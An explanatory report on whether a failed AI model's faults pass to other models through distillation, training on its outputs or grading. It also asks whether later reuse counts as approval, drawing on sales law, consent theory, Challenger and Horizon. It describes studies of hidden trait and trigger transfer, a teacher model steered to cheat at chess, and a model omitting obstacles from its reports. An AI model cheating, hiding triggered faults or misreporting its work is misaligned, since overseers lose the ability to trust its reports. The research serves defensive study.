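There are four main ways to reuse a failed model. A developer may keep training its weights and release the result as a new version. It may distil the model, often by training another model to match the probability the failed one gives to each possible next word. It may train another model on data that includes text or code the failed model wrote. Or it may have the failed model grade another model's answers and use the grades in training. The last three methods don't reuse the failed model's weights, so a developer might expect them not to pass on the fault, especially if it filters the data.

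Filtering a failed model's outputs may not keep its faults out of a model trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest without mentioning owls. The student came to prefer owls too. In other experiments, teachers with harmful tendencies passed them on through numbers, code and written reasoning. This mostly happened when the teacher and student had started from the same base model. For instance, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

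Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by this shared origin. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights slightly away from the base model's. If a student starts from the same base and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on any subject, each training step tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction, so the student picks up the trait too. Training a student with different starting weights on the same outputs doesn't necessarily have this effect.

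Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the student received. In one set of runs, students of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was at most 13.1%, not far above the 8.9% before training.

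Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed this in November in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They chose the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each method. With 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. Full training also passed on the preference, but only with far more data. Both groups found little transfer from full training on a small dataset. Developers of commercial models often use large datasets, so they can't rely on that result.

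*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models with public histories to test how much a shared origin matters when a teacher model passes on a preference for an animal through number lists. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any untreated student did, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, typically by 0.8 points, although in one such run the preference rose by 61.1 points. A different origin therefore makes transfer through number lists much weaker but does not rule it out.

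### Further training and distillation

A model retrained from the same weights keeps whatever the retraining did not change. *Sleeper Agents* and *Conditional misalignment* showed that faults can survive when they appear only in response to a trigger. It is not known how often accidental faults survive, or how long a successful repair lasts as training continues. The developer should run the usual full retest and add a kind of test that nobody used to guide the repair. It should also make the test questions resemble the data that caused the fault, with the same formats and standing instructions. It should repeat all these tests after each later stage of training, though they may still miss a trigger that nobody thought of.

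Distillation can pass on behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, as well as general preferences such as a liking for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The teachers did so for 95.5% of these prompts and never for others. Student models then learned only from the teachers' lists of numbers and the probabilities behind them, with no names or French. The students still answered in French for 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name, and never for others.

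This matters for retrained models because these teachers would have passed any test that did not include a woman's name. A model whose fault appears only with a trigger may therefore pass on both the fault and the trigger, and ordinary testing could easily miss them. If one test prompt in a hundred contained the trigger, a student that showed the fault 23.5% of the time when triggered would have about a 49% chance of completing 300 runs without showing it.

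Dubiński and colleagues also adjusted a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated at a computer chess game it could not otherwise win. Its students, again trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before this training. In another experiment, a student became better at counting letters after training on answers about other things from a teacher with that skill. A student with a different base model from the teacher's scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

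Using a different base model for the student than for the teacher may offer less protection in some forms of distillation. Tang and colleagues also had student models write their own text while the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and among the smaller models a shared origin did not consistently strengthen the transfer. Removing animal names from the probabilities greatly reduced the effect, so the students had been learning partly from a fairly direct signal that was absent from the visible text.

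None of this establishes that scheming or a tendency to overstep instructions would survive distillation of a large commercial model. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that complex traits can transfer, but their student models were always weaker than their teachers, and some experiments used training settings that strengthened transfer. However, commercial datasets are larger and more varied, and may cover subjects related to the fault, which could make transfer stronger.

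To detect an inherited fault, a developer can train a second student in the same way from a sound version of the teacher and compare the two students. This separates what the first student inherited from what any training on such data would have changed. The tests should include the standing instructions from training, since Nief and colleagues found that the trait could largely disappear without them. The developer should also test for the fault indirectly, because in Feng and colleagues' experiments many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word but mentioned their teacher's favourite when answering everyday questions.

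Developers may also be able to detect a fault inside the student before it misbehaves, if they know which pattern of internal activity represents that fault. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student's internal activity shifts steadily towards the pattern that represents the trait in the teacher, while that of students trained on neutral data barely does. This method may miss complicated faults, though. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to reproduce the transferred skills by adding a single pattern of this sort to a model, the skills worked less well on unfamiliar questions than those the students had learned.

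### The failed model's text as training data

Text contains less information than the probabilities behind it, and in some experiments it passed on much less. When Dubiński and colleagues withheld the probabilities, they needed 4.5 million lists of numbers to transfer the habit of answering in French, 50 times as many as when they included them. The student model answered in French for 17.0% of prompts with a woman's name at one point in training and for 8.5% at the end. A small amount of text from a failed model is therefore safer to reuse than a large amount.

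Ordinary prose can also carry a fault in more obvious ways. Tang and colleagues mention two experiments in which preferences passed through filtered prose between models from different families, even though the models had no common base. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI models reading one of these datasets could often find traces of the preference. It is therefore worth reading a failed model's essays before reusing them, though reading its lists of numbers would probably reveal nothing. Askin and colleagues' student models became misaligned even though another model had screened their training data for visible misbehaviour, so such filtering is not enough.

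But training on a failed model's text does not necessarily preserve the model's fault. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74% of the agents' methods used answers written by the model they were trying to repair. For sycophancy, nearly all of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Whether the fault persists depends on which answers the developer selects and what it trains the model to do with them.

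The biggest unknown is how much a fault spreads when the failed model's text is a small part of a huge and varied dataset. A developer can test this on a small scale by training two models that differ only in whether the dataset includes that text, then giving both the test that the original model failed. Both should start from the same base model as the failed one, since a different base might hide the problem. The developer also needs to record which documents the failed model wrote, so that it can leave them out of one model's dataset and remove them later if necessary.

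### The failed model as a grader

Using a failed model as a grader looks like the safest choice, because the new model never trains on its text. Askin and colleagues tested something close to this. They took Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and trained copies of it to give harmful answers about medicine or sport. These copies then taught a sound copy, using only harmless prompts. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. The students' rates depended on how they learned and on what material:

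| How the student learned | General requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| From the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| From the teacher's text and its probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| From its own text, with the teacher rating how likely each word was | 67.2% | 24.5% |

When the training material was general requests, a teacher that only rated the student's words was at least as harmful as one that wrote the training text. Maths problems passed on much less of the fault, though there were six times as many. In a similar experiment, Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before training on the rest, but the student still became just as misaligned. Choosing harmless material reduces the transfer, but a sound teacher matters more. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students a sound teacher, all three methods reduced misaligned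 answers almost to the original model's level.

Graders usually give an answer a single mark, which contains far less information than a rating of every word. Feng and colleagues tested a method closer to ordinary grading. They took pairs of existing answers, each with one answer marked as better, and measured how much a biasing instruction increased a model's preference for that answer. They then trained a student model on the pairs with the largest increase. The student could pick up the bias even though the biased model had written none of the answers. However, the bias did not transfer in some set-ups, and selecting the most affected pairs makes transfer more likely than it would be in everyday grading.

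A grader can also spread its fault without any hidden signal, by rewarding it. A model that omits obstacles from its reports, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes did, may give full marks to another model's incomplete reports. The second model then learns to omit obstacles too. This can happen whether or not the two models share a base model.

It is unclear how much of a fault passes through a single overall mark, or whether mixing the failed model's grades with those of people or other models dilutes it. A developer can test the grader directly by planting omissions in some reports, leaving others complete, and counting how many omissions the grader catches. A grader built on a different base model should mark the same reports, because two versions of one model may miss the same things. The developer should then train one student on each set of grades and give both students the acceptance test that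 the first grader failed. People should write the answer key for that test, because the failed model could pass a student that shares its fault.

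## Does later reuse or partial deployment count as approval?

Suppose a developer builds a bookkeeping assistant and tests whether its reports are honest. The assistant passes if it falsely claims to have checked an account in at most 0.2% of jobs. It does so in 2%, and the company rejects it. Three months later, the company's own accountants are using it every day, though nobody has retested it. A sales manager cites their use as proof that the assistant is ready for customers.

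Whether he is right depends on what he means by approval. He may mean that the law now treats the company as having accepted the model, that someone with the authority to do so has permitted this use, or that the people using the model share responsibility for what it does. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a firm can legally accept a product without any manager deciding to, and an engineer can be partly to blame for harm done by a model that nobody authorised.

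### What a buyer accepts by using a product

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, has detailed rules on when a buyer has accepted goods. If goods fail to match the contract in any respect, the buyer may reject them all, accept them all, or accept some "commercial units" and reject the rest (section 2-601; New York State Senate, *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery*). A commercial unit is whatever the trade sells as a single whole. A buyer who accepts part of a unit has accepted the whole unit (section 2-606; Nebraska Legislature, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-606*, 1963).

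A hospital that orders one program for chest scans and another for bone scans could therefore keep the first and reject the second, if sellers normally offer them separately. It could not accept a single program's readings of adults and reject its readings of children. Even if the hospital decided never to use the program on children, it would still have bought the whole program.

Under Section 2-606, a buyer can accept goods in three ways. It can tell the seller that the goods conform, or that it will keep them despite their faults. It can fail to reject them after a reasonable opportunity to inspect. Or it can do something inconsistent with the seller's ownership, such as selling them to someone else.

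Posner (1998), in *Micro Data Base Systems, Inc. v. Dharma Systems, Inc*, applied these rules to software with known faults. Dharma had adapted a database program for MDBS, which supplied it to Unisys, a contractor, for sale to the IRS, the American tax authority. The last $25,000 of Dharma's price fell due on "Acceptance by Unisys". Unisys reported ten defects but still sold five copies to the IRS and paid MDBS the final instalment. MDBS withheld the $25,000 from Dharma, arguing that Unisys had rejected the program. Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, held that Unisys had accepted it. He reasoned that Unisys could not have sold software it had not bought, and that the sale also showed the defects were too minor to justify rejection.

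The judgment also explains why silence can count as acceptance. Sellers need to know whether the buyer has accepted the product so that they can repair faults, and the rule saves paperwork. It also discourages buyers who have changed their minds from inventing faults later. But Posner was reluctant to rely on silence alone. Unisys had received a trial version eleven months before it complained, although the contract gave it only 20 days to inspect. Because the parties might have planned a quick check followed by a thorough one, Posner treated the sale to the IRS as decisive.

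A buyer who uses a product to find out whether it works has usually not accepted it. OregonLaws' *What constitutes acceptance of goods* summarises a 1979 case in which a company leased equipment to a customer who found it unacceptable. The customer had used the equipment while inspecting it, and the company had used it while trying to correct the problems. The court held that neither use was acceptance. This matters for AI because a buyer can hardly judge a model without running it. An insurer that tries a claims program on last year's claims is clearly inspecting it. If the insurer uses the program's output to pay this year's claims, the seller has a much better argument that the inspection is over.

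A buyer who accepts goods must pay the contract price and loses the right to reject them, according to the textbook chapter *Performance by Buyer*. Section 2-608 allows the buyer to revoke acceptance if a fault substantially reduces the goods' value to that buyer. The buyer must either have reasonably expected the seller to repair the fault, or have missed it because it was hard to find or the seller had given assurances. The buyer must also revoke within a reasonable time. A deployer that knew a model had failed and expected no repair would probably have no grounds for revoking.

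### Contracts that treat live use as acceptance

Software contracts often replace "reasonable time" with a deadline. *Sam Business Systems Ltd v Hedley and Company* (Bowsher, 2002) is an English case about such a contract. Hedley's, a small firm of stockbrokers, bought a replacement for its old computer system because it feared the system would stop working at the end of 1999. It had 30 days for acceptance tests and had to report any failures in writing. If faults remained 90 days after delivery, it could start a procedure for rejecting the software and getting its money back. The contract treated the software as accepted unless Hedley's gave valid written notice.

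Serious problems appeared as soon as Hedley's new system went live. The supplier fixed many of them, but others followed. Hedley's used the system for 16 or 17 months before claiming back everything it had paid, and it had never started the rejection procedure. Mondaq's *rejecting defective software has its limitations* reports that the court ruled Hedley's should have rejected the software when it had the chance, at the acceptance stage. Samia, an American buyer, made a similar mistake when it sent no written notice within its 30-day acceptance period, and it lost most of its claims, according to Mass Law Blog.

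The two judges disagreed about how many faults a buyer should tolerate. Posner remarked that every computer program has bugs, while Bowsher held that a system sold as tried and tested should have none, and that any bugs it has are defects. But the products were different, since Dharma's program was custom work and Hedley's had bought a ready-made package. A seller who states an AI system's error rate in the contract can reasonably say that the buyer agreed to that many errors, but one who advertises the system as fully proven has a weaker case for excusing them.

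Some contracts go further and treat live use itself as acceptance. In *Patsystems Pte Ltd v PT Bursa Komoditi Dan Derivatif Indonesia*, Chionh (2019) decided a dispute in Singapore over trading software for an Indonesian exchange. The contract treated the software as accepted if the exchange sent no notice within 45 business days or used the software "in a live environment", and in any case by 30 November 2009. The exchange signed off the acceptance tests the day before that date and began trading in December. It later withheld maintenance fees, complaining of faults, and lost the case. Because the exchange had also signed off the tests, the case does not show that live use alone would have counted as acceptance.

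In the same judgment, Chionh warned against reading too much into inaction. The supplier had sent only one invoice in about two years, and the exchange took this as evidence that the supplier had agreed to let it withhold payment until it received a new system. Chionh found that the two companies had been negotiating but had made no such agreement, and that any comfort the exchange took from the missing invoices was "wholly self-induced".

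### Why these rules do not fit a developer's own model

Sales law fits a deployer that has bought a system from someone else, but not a developer that has rejected its own model, because there is no seller. The developer already owns the model, so using it cannot be inconsistent with anyone else's ownership. No supplier is waiting to learn whether it must make repairs or will get paid. The accountants in the example have therefore not "accepted" the bookkeeping assistant in the UCC's sense.

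The developer may still be breaking the law, for example if its safety framework under California's act ruled out such use by staff. That would be a reason to penalise the company, but it would not mean the model had been accepted.

The UCC's rules may not apply to every deployer, because Article 2 covers goods and many deployers only rent access to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Posner treated custom software as goods under New Hampshire law but noted that an Indiana court had classed it as a service. If a court treats access to a model as a service, the deployer's position will depend more on its contract.

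Acceptance in sales law also determines whether the buyer must pay and can still return the product, not whether the product is safe. A hospital that has accepted a faulty scan reader and lost the right to return it can still switch it off, and should do so if patients are at risk.

### Who can authorise a use?

A use is authorised within an organisation when somebody with the power to permit it has done so. For example, the Georgia Technology Authority's *System Implementation and Acceptance* sets minimum criteria for state agencies putting a new system into service, including functional and security tests, a back-out plan, and approval by the chief information officer or another designated executive. If an agency's staff used a system for a year without that approval, the system would still be unapproved and their use unauthorised.

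A case is harder to judge when those in charge knew about the use and did nothing. The philosopher A. John Simmons examined when silence amounts to consent in a 1976 article and later in a book. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of the article, he defines consenting as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act.

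Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who moves the next board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and so the members have consented. He regards this consent as just as binding as a spoken "aye", but only under five conditions:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
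2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Suppose the managers of the bookkeeping assistant email an 80-page test report to the company's review board on a Friday evening. They write that they will give the assistant to the accounts department on Monday "unless we hear otherwise", and no one replies.

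Board members who did not open the email were unaware of the request. Those who opened it may have missed the failed honesty test on page 60, and if so, they did not know what they were being asked to permit. The deadline was clear, but a weekend is hardly a reasonable period. Objecting is not easy if the company expects objectors to run their own tests, and what members would suffer for objecting depends on how the company treats people who do. Simmons thinks consent would still be valid if members were nervous about the chairman, but not if objecting meant they had to resign and forfeit company benefits. By his conditions, the board's silence does not authorise anything.

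A better request for permission would state in its first line that the model failed its honesty criterion. It would cover one department for 60 days, allow a week for replies, and let any member stop the plan with a one-line answer. Silence could then count as consent, but only to that limited use.

For its silence to count as approval, the board must also have the power to approve. Simmons's definition implies that people can consent only to what would otherwise need their permission. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, so its silence could not authorise a release and would at most suggest that the group had no objection.

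Simmons also distinguishes an act of consent from an attitude of approval. A board member who thinks the assistant is dangerous but knowingly lets the deadline for objections pass has consented, while a colleague who praises it over lunch has not. People sometimes consent because they are embarrassed to be the only one objecting, so a company that wants to know what its reviewers think has to ask each of them.

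The philosopher Joseph Raz puts more weight on what people believe they are doing. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes Raz's definition, under which people consent if they believe that their behaviour will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because they hold this belief, and that observers will understand it this way. A manager who puts a rejected model into service knowing that company rules treat this as approval would have approved it, even if he was only trying to meet a deadline. An engineer who opens the model from a shared folder, unaware that anyone will take this as approval, would not have approved it. Simmons would agree about the engineer, since he calls unintentional binding consent "a patent absurdity".

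Simmons was mainly arguing against John Locke's view that people consent to a government by living in its territory. A company might similarly argue that employees who disliked its use of a failed model consented to it by not resigning. Joseph Tussman argued that residence does count as consent if people understand the choice, because an unpleasant alternative is still an alternative. Simmons replies that people who emigrate may lose their home, family and friends, which may be a disaster for them. People who resign usually lose less, but the loss can still be severe for someone whose visa depends on the job. Most employees also have no power to authorise the model, so staying affects, at most, their share of the responsibility.

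### How NASA's exceptions became normal

A board can also give real consent so often that its original criterion stops mattering. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in November 1981. They studied it, concluded that the rings had enough margin, and kept flying. In 1983 NASA waived its requirement for a dependable backup seal at these joints. After worse damage in 1985, NASA made the problem a launch constraint, which meant that somebody had to resolve or formally waive it before each flight. Managers waived it for every flight that followed, including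 Challenger's last.

Vaughan first thought the waivers broke the rules, then found that the rules provided for them. The people who signed them mostly believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. They treated damage as normal if it stayed within what they had already accepted, and when it got slightly worse, that became the baseline for the next decision. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". Her account is more worrying for a careful company than a story about reckless managers would be, because it shows that people can complete every form and still end up accepting something they would never have agreed to at the start.

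Past success made the waivers look more reasonable than they were. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A good record would mean even less with the bookkeeping assistant. Its fault is writing reports that look correct but aren't, so the accountants could go months without complaining because they hadn't noticed the errors.

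New evidence can still justify renewing an exception, but a request that relies mainly on the board having granted the last one is a warning sign.

### How the Post Office came to rely on Horizon

In September 1999, Britain's Post Office accepted Horizon, a branch accounting system built by ICL, which Fujitsu owned. Several faults were still unresolved, including one that made sets of accounting data disagree. The Post Office set conditions for dealing with them and resumed the national roll-out in January 2000. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams later examined this period and the system's later history.

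The Post Office went on to use Horizon's figures to demand money from the sub-postmasters who ran its branches and to prosecute hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. For most of this period, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had little chance of finding any. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts.

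Accepting a system with known faults can be sensible, and the Post Office's handling of complaints probably did more harm than its decision to accept Horizon. The system also changed so much over the years that the bugs behind later shortfalls were not necessarily those of 1999. But the case shows how heavily people can rely on an old acceptance. A system that is right nearly all the time can be good enough for keeping branch accounts, because staff can correct the occasional mistake. Convicting somebody of theft requires figures that are right for that person's branch on the days in question, and no general acceptance test can establish that.

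### Three views of what reuse means

People tend to hold one of three views about reusing a failed model. The authorities discussed above partly support each view, but they concern purchases and governments, and none settles the question for a developer that reuses its own AI model.

On the strictest view, using a model counts as approving it. An organisation's actions are better evidence of what it accepts than its files are. A company that calls a model unfit and then lets it keep the accounts either doesn't believe its own verdict or doesn't care about it. Outsiders can sometimes see that a company is using a model, but they rarely see the minutes of its review board. And if use did not count as approval, a company could protect itself by labelling a model "rejected" while still profiting from its work. Posner reasoned this way about a buyer when he treated the sale to the IRS as proof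 that Unisys had accepted the program.

But if using a model counted as approving it, anyone could get a rejected model approved by using it despite the rejection. Researchers who study a model's faults would also count as having approved those faults.

Others hold that **approval covers only the use that somebody reviewed**. A board that has evidence only about invented accounts has no basis for approving work on real ones. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners did not imply that the public should have it. Boeing's *Computer Software Acceptance*, a standard clause for its suppliers, applies a version of this view by letting Boeing run, test, modify or otherwise use software before final acceptance without thereby accepting it. The weakness of this view is that a company can divide its plans into uses so small that none looks serious, and nobody reviews the total.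 NASA's launch waivers were similarly narrow, each covering one flight.

According to the remaining view, **reuse is not approval, but it brings responsibility**. Simmons describes acts that bind people as if they had consented, although they haven't. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to respect the umpire's decisions without having agreed to, because they are taking advantage of an established scheme. Similarly, a company that benefits from a failed model's work may owe the people affected as much care as if it had approved the model. It would have to watch for the known fault, warn those who rely on the results and repair any damage. The earlier rejection would be no excuse, since it proves that the company knew about the fault.

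Simmons was explaining duties to obey, so he does not show that such a company must compensate anyone. A general claim that everybody is responsible can also leave no specific person in charge of checking the reports, and it comes too late for the accountant who wants to know on Monday morning whether she may open the program.

The best answer combines the last two views. Approval should cover only the use that a competent person reviewed, so that staff know what they may do. A company should be responsible for how it actually uses a model, whether or not anyone approved that use, so that it gains nothing by avoiding a decision. If a company claims it never relied on a model, its use of the model is good evidence against that claim, and a contract can give that use more weight.

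### Five ways to reuse the bookkeeping assistant

Four questions help to decide what a particular reuse amounts to. Could the fault cause the same harm as before? Do the people relying on the results know about it? Has anyone reviewed this use afresh? And has anyone recorded its limits? For the rejected bookkeeping assistant, the answers might look like this:

| Reuse | Same hazard? | Fault known? | Fresh review needed | Limits to record |
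|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research in a sandbox | No, if nobody relies on the reports | Yes, it is the subject of the research | Containment | Researchers, end date, no use of the reports |
| Use by staff | Yes, in the company's own accounts | To the accountants, if someone tells them | The planned work, with its real permissions | Department, tasks, checks by people |
| Trial with selected customers | Yes, in their accounts | Only if the company tells them | The whole product, before the trial | Customers, period, number of errors that ends the trial |
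| Smaller distilled model | Possibly, if it inherits the fault | To the developer, rarely to users | Full test, including the one the original failed | The original's name and fault |
| Retrained successor | Less, if the repair is real | To the developer | Full retest with fresh cases | The exact version that passed |

**Research in a sandbox** implies the least approval. If ten researchers give the assistant made-up financial accounts to find out why it lies, they have not approved it for bookkeeping, and nobody outside the sandbox depends on what it writes. That changes if its work leaves the sandbox. Training another model on the assistant's reports, for example, is a separate use that needs its own decision.

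**Use by staff** is the case the sales manager cited. If the accountants give the assistant 500 jobs a month, they can expect about ten false reports. If they recheck every job, the assistant saves them little work. If they recheck a random tenth, they will miss about nine of the ten false reports. The company's auditors and tax authority also rely on the accounts and don't know about the fault. A manager could authorise this use after a proper review, but in the example nobody did. The sales manager is therefore wrong to treat the accountants' daily use of a rejected model as approval, and the company is responsible for any errors the model puts into the accounts.

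**A trial with selected customers** is a deployment, even if the company calls it a test. Twenty customers with 300 jobs a month each would receive about 120 false reports a month. They can agree to that risk if the company tells them which criterion the model failed and lets them leave easily, but they cannot agree on behalf of employees who get the wrong pay. If the company goes ahead, it has approved only the trial, because twenty willing customers who check everything do not show how the product would serve 20,000 who don't. The customers also need to read their contracts, because a trial on real accounts may count as the "live" use that makes them owners of a faulty product.

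Releasing **a smaller distilled model** does not approve the original for bookkeeping, but it does mean the company decided that the original was good enough to train another model. A fault can pass from one to the other, so the small model should take the honesty test that the original failed, with the same 0.2% limit, although the company might say that the rejection does not apply to a different product. OpenAI's framework usually treats distilled models more lightly, but that would not be enough here because the framework's thresholds do not cover honesty.

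**A retrained successor** can be approved in its own right. About 1,500 jobs without a false claim would be reasonable evidence that its rate is below 0.2%, if the test is fair and uses fresh cases. A pass would apply only to the successor, so it would not make the old checkpoint acceptable or excuse the months in which the accountants used it. For the same reason, OpenAI did not approve GPT-6.1 Astra by continuing to refine the model behind it. But a company that leaves the model unchanged and raises the limit from 0.2% to 2% has approved the model it once rejected, even if it gives that model a new name.

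### A record that keeps reuse from looking like approval

Boeing's clause is a useful model for a buyer because it separates using software from accepting it. It also keeps the seller's warranties in force if Boeing knowingly accepts software that does not meet the contract. But it works because the seller has agreed to it. A deployer has to negotiate an exception to a live-use clause before the pilot begins, because a note in its own files cannot cancel the clause. It then has to report faults to the seller in writing before the deadline.

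A developer that reuses its own model needs no seller's agreement, so an internal record can do most of the work. For the research on the bookkeeping assistant, it might read:

> Checkpoint 14 failed the honesty criterion on 3 June (2.0% false claims against a limit of 0.2%) and remains rejected. Six named researchers may run it on invented accounts in the isolated laboratory until 30 September. Nobody may rely on its reports or train another model on them. The review board authorised this use on 10 June, with one member objecting. Any other use, or any extension, needs a new decision.

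The words "remains rejected" make clear that the permission does not change the verdict. Naming the researchers and the end date makes a breach easy to recognise, and the sentence about the reports covers reuse that would otherwise leave no trace of the original model. The recorded objection shows that the board was not unanimous. If the board renews the permission, the new entry should give the number of earlier renewals and compare the latest evidence with the 0.2% limit, so that reviewers can see how far they have moved from it.

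If staff or customers will use the system, the record should also name the person who watches for the fault and can stop the use, and state how the people affected will learn about errors. A permission that depends on accountants checking the reports should specify how many they check, because "with human oversight" could mean checking every report or almost none.

Written limits on use don't help if people ignore them. When MDBS sent Unisys six copies of Dharma's program, its covering letter said they were for "acceptance testing" and prohibited further distribution. Unisys sold five of them to the IRS, and Posner based his decision on that sale. If access logs show 400 employees using a model that the record reserves for six researchers, the record will mainly prove that the company knew the limits.
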